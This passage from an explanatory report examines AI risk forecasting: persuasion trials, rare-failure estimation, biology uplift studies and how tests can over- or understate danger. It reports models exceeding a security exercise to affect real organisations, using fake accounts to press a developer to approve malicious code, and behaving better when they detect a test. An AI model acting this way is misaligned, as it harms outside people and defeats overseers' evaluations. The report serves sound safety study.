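| AI systems | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

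The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The researchers had paid people to have all of these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight. One group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant,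 and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

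The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% had still seen no mention. That explains only part of the weak effect, because a passing remark evidently also persuades much less than an argument. If the whole effect fell on the 60% who did see a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still roughly a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

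The delays seen in products therefore carry over to persuasion better than to the other dangers. AI can already persuade, but people have to choose to talk to it, just as they had to choose to book a flight by voice. An openly persuasive chatbot would need to reach only about 5% of people to move the average by the same single point, and a campaign could conceivably pay for that reach or disguise the chatbot as entertainment. But Velez and colleagues expect open persuasion to provoke a backlash and to be easier to regulate than hidden persuasion. They also chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, so hidden persuasion on a subject like abortion would probably have even less effect.

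### Behaviour too rare to appear in testing

The repeated-attempts formula works against developers, because a rare failure that testing will probably miss can become almost certain in wide use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100 million uses. Developers who run 10,000 tests have a 0.01% chance of seeing it even once. In a billion uses it will happen about ten times, and the chance that it never happens is roughly 1 in 22,000.

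Rare failures matter here too, but now they cause harm instead of delaying the product. If 10,000 tests produce no harmful incidents, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300,000 incidents in a billion uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate such rates before release. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a question it refuses a hundred times in a row may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. A tester who measures it learns something from every question, including those that never got a harmful answer during testing.

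The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Keep the ten riskiest questions.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a risky question is.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

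The double logarithm is less strange than it looks. Write each probability as a power of ten, so that one in a million has an exponent of 6, leaving out the minus sign. The straight line means that the exponent of the riskiest question shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows, where the exponent falls by a third, and forecasts the others:

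| Questions asked | Exponent | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions would almost certainly see no harmful answer. After users had asked a million, at least one of them would have found a question that gets a harmful answer about once in fifteen tries.

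To get the overall risk, the developer multiplies each question's chance of staying harmless and subtracts the product from 1. This is the repeated-attempts formula, except that p can differ between attempts. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single question was very dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the worse error here because they falsely reassure a developer.

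A second set of tests covered misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power or resisting shutdown. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different kinds of assistant and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may have little to do with what it would do as an agent with real tools.

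Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good enough to decide whether a problem needs attention before release, but too coarse for a promise of safety. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and going from 1,000 test questions to a billion requires a factor of a million. The models tested were Claude versions from 2024. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers did, but attackers deliberately ask different ones.

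Anthropic's incidents show how much that last assumption matters, because the harmful behaviour was common within a rare situation. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found no other case as serious, which puts the rate at about one incident per 120 million transcripts. When the company rebuilt the situation in a simulation, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

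Extrapolating from the existing tests would not have predicted this, because Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasting method continuously on a model's live traffic. This would pick up new kinds of request as people begin to make them, but only after the model had been released.

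## Whether tests of dangerous capabilities overstate or understate the danger

Before people use a model, developers have no live traffic to monitor and must judge from tests whether it has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm if somebody misused it or if the system acted on it unprompted. High test scores made translation systems look more useful than they were. If scores overstate danger in the same way, developers will restrict models unnecessarily, but if scores understate it, developers might not have clear evidence of the danger until a disaster happens.

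### Four kinds of evidence

Evaluators rely mostly on written questions, simulated tasks, trials with people and real incidents. Any of these can mislead in either direction:

| Evidence | Why it may overstate the danger | Why it may understate the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowing the answer is only part of doing the work | Once models score near the maximum, further progress doesn't show |
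| Simulated tasks | A practice network has no alert defenders, and nobody has to carry out a written plan | Testers may give the model poor tools or too little time |
| Trials with people | The organisers supply the equipment and materials | Participants are usually beginners, and the models are old by the time the results appear |
| Incidents | A badly configured test may not resemble ordinary use | Nobody counts the incidents that nobody notices |

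The Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known set of written questions on biological danger, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and o3 beat 94% of them. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all outperform the experts, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

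The experts get fewer than a quarter of the questions right and still work with viruses for a living, so the score can't be a direct measure of ability in the laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Its results for a newer language model cover only the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need an image.

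### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether such knowledge helps beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Participants had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and worked alone on five tasks, three of which modelled the central stages of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

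Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 55.3% of the others. However, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

With only nine successes, the main result is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the low rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence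 against a large benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. An earlier laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), with only about ten participants, also found a small benefit that could be due to chance.

Beginners gain far more from AI on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as beginners without it. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they failed to use some of the models' knowledge even when no lab work was involved.

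Hong and colleagues saw several reasons for such losses. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner can't easily recognize a wrong answer. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

This is the strongest argument that tests overstate the danger, and it is fairly convincing for written questions and beginners. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one piece of work, so a real project would be even harder.

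The trial is much weaker evidence about people with training. In a written planning exercise reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans had flaws. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced people, who are probably the first people AI could help reach a dangerous level of ability. The models have also improved since 2025. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strict biological filters (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Uplift is the extra ability people get from AI.

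### How tests can miss a danger

A model's score depends on its scaffold, the tools and instructions it is given. A tester who tries only one scaffold can badly underestimate a model, as happened with GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. Attackers can spend months after a model's release looking for a better one. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their own results as a worst case, since specialised biology tools already make fewer mistakes than the models they tested.

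Saturated tests cause a different problem. A test of a dangerous capability is most informative when the model fails, because a model that can't answer questions any real project would depend on probably can't help much with the project. Passing is weaker evidence of danger, since the project also requires things the test leaves out. So when models begin to pass, evaluators lose evidence of safety without getting clear evidence of danger. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with less conviction. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

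Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether that was because of better training or because the models detected the test.

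A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same score as one that has really improved. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of real situations of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 20% × (1 − 0.9), or 2%. A model whose real rate has fallen to 2% would give the same result. Testers could distinguish the two by making the tests more realistic, because the first model's measured rate would then rise towards 20% while the second's would stay at 2%.

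A model could also behave worse if it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models discounted signs that their targets were real. Tests that look artificial can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

### What METR's reassurance rested on

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out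 misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing from it.

Reassurance of this kind lasts only until capabilities improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That verdict came almost four months later, about as long as a time horizon takes to double, and an early warning threshold is not much use if nobody can tell for that long whether a model has crossed it.

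METR had relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's tests before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment. Some of METR's confidence came from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in the February report on automated research inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

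An early version of that same model had broken into a real outside system in January, during a security exercise, but nobody knew this in March. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the case, which was discovered only in August. Because the break-in happened in a test, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems.

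Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on such tests.

The arguments for overstatement and understatement are strongest for different dangers. Written biology questions exaggerate what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Tests of whether a model would act against its developers are more likely to understate the danger, because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

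### Forecasts that were too late and too early

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the test's developers found that o3 already had, so those forecasts were more than five years too late.

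The two risk figures imply that an early result seemed unlikely. If q is the chance of AI matching the team by early 2026, the date the question assumed, then the overall risk must be at least q × 1.5%. Since the overall risk was 0.3%, q can be at most 20%. Group medians don't have to satisfy this limit exactly, but it is consistent with the late dates.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three central tasks:

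| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated the beginners most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance.

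Forecasters therefore expected the test result too late and the practical benefit too soon. Both errors led them to underestimate the gap between the two, and a single date for "dangerous AI biology" would have hidden that gap.

The experts' conditional forecast hasn't held up well either. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median risk was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. The forecasters were different people from the earlier group, and the later definition also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, o3's passing the test evidently alarmed the later group much less than the earlier group had expected.

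The record is thinner for cyberattacks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an NCSC report, correctly predicted that attackers would use commercial and open models. It also called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably counts as one because nobody directed the agents, although they were taking a test and no criminal had launched them. If it does count, the report was right about adoption but underestimated how soon AI could carry out such attacks, though two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern.

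### A forecast with four dates

Forecasters can avoid hiding the gaps by dating the stages separately:

1. Name a specific event for the demonstration, the test score, reliable use and the first serious harm.
2. Estimate each gap from cases with similar features, such as cheap checking and harmless failures.
3. Decide which earlier event the harm has to wait for, and give each answer a probability.
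4. Revise the later dates whenever one of the events happens.

The following example uses invented numbers and concerns an AI's ability to take over an organisation's computer network without human help. Security companies would like to use it to test their clients' defences, and criminals would like to use it for extortion.

| Event | What would count | Gap | Start of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A laboratory's agent takes over one practice network | – | 2027 |
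| Test score | An agent succeeds on 80% of networks it hasn't seen | 1 year after the demonstration | 2028 |
| Reliable use | Security companies run agents unattended on clients' live networks | 5 years after the test score | 2033 |
| First serious harm, if it waits for reliable use | An attack by agents closes a hospital for a week | 2 years after reliable use | 2035 |
| First serious harm, if it doesn't wait | The same | 2 years after the test score | 2030 |

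Reliable use takes much longer to arrive because a security company can't risk crashing a client's systems. Criminals don't have that worry, so they may need only the ability that the test measured to cause harm. Without the assumption that harm must wait for reliable use, the expected date of harm moves five years earlier, with no change in the technology.

The two-year gaps are medians, and they correspond to a chance of about 30% a year once harm becomes possible. If harm doesn't require reliable use, the chance that it happens in the five years before 2033 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A forecaster who gives that case a probability of 60% would put the overall chance of harm before 2033 at 50%. A government that treated reliable use as its warning would then have an even chance of getting the warning after the first serious attack.

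Protection also takes time to build. If it takes three years, the chance that the first serious attack comes before the protection is ready depends heavily on when the work starts:

| Work starts at | Protection ready | Chance of earlier harm, if harm waits | If it doesn't | Combined (40% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, 2027 | 2030 | 0% | 51% | 31% |
| Test score, 2028 | 2031 | 0% | 66% | 39% |
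| Reliable use, 2033 | 2036 | 66% | 94% | 83% |

In this example, starting at the test score instead of the demonstration adds only eight percentage points of risk and gives the government a year of better evidence. Waiting for reliable use adds another 44 percentage points.

### The cost of acting at a demonstration

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for a large group of governments, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

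Critics think such evidence is too weak to justify much action. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage, often speculative, and weak in their methods. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences than restrict models, since better defences also help against attackers who don't use AI. Early restrictions also have drawbacks. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous virology questions will block some questions from people developing vaccines.

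The cost of false alarms can go into the same example. Compared with waiting for reliable use, acting at the demonstration is worth an extra cost of up to

f × g × e × L

f is the share of such demonstrations that lead to a real danger, and g is the chance that the first attack comes after early protection would be ready but before late protection would be. From the table, g is 83% − 31%, or 52%. e is the share of attacks that the protection prevents, and L is the loss from an attack. Suppose one demonstration in five leads to a real danger, protection prevents half of attacks, and an attack costs $10 billion. Acting early is worth up to 0.2 × 0.52 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $520 million. If only one demonstration in fifty leads to a real danger, acting early is worth up to $52 million.

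Much of the disagreement is about f, and the history of AI has examples that support both sides. The perfect car ride of 2014 came more than a decade before general use, whereas agents went from contest problems to open problems in mathematics in about a year. L matters just as much, because a pandemic could cost trillions, which would justify early action even if f were tiny, provided the measures worked.

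Forecasters think some safeguards would reduce the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. But safeguards can be less effective in practice than in theory. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, one of the company's filters had a gap for eleven months before anybody there noticed.

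Once a dangerous capability has been demonstrated, it is reasonable for governments to adopt cheap, reversible measures, such as screening DNA orders, even if most demonstrations never lead to practical use. Expensive restrictions need better evidence, but waiting until the capability is reliable in everyday use would usually take too long. The case for acting early is stronger for cyberattacks, which have already increased even though AI agents are not yet dependable. In biology, the delay between a high test score and practical use seems longer, but a mistake could kill far more people.

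Anyone who thinks the biology tests exaggerate the danger should reconsider if a repeat of the Boston trial with current models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said that result would raise their estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. Evidence that AI greatly helps trained biologists in a real laboratory should count for even more.

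Those who think the tests understate the danger should become less worried if people with good tools and months of practice still gained little. For misalignment, the most useful result would be that bad behaviour stayed rare as tests became harder to distinguish from real work.

Either side would need larger trials to support its view. It would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in the Boston trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The forecasters expect a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a 7% success rate among people using AI. In a group of 77, that would be about one more success than last time.
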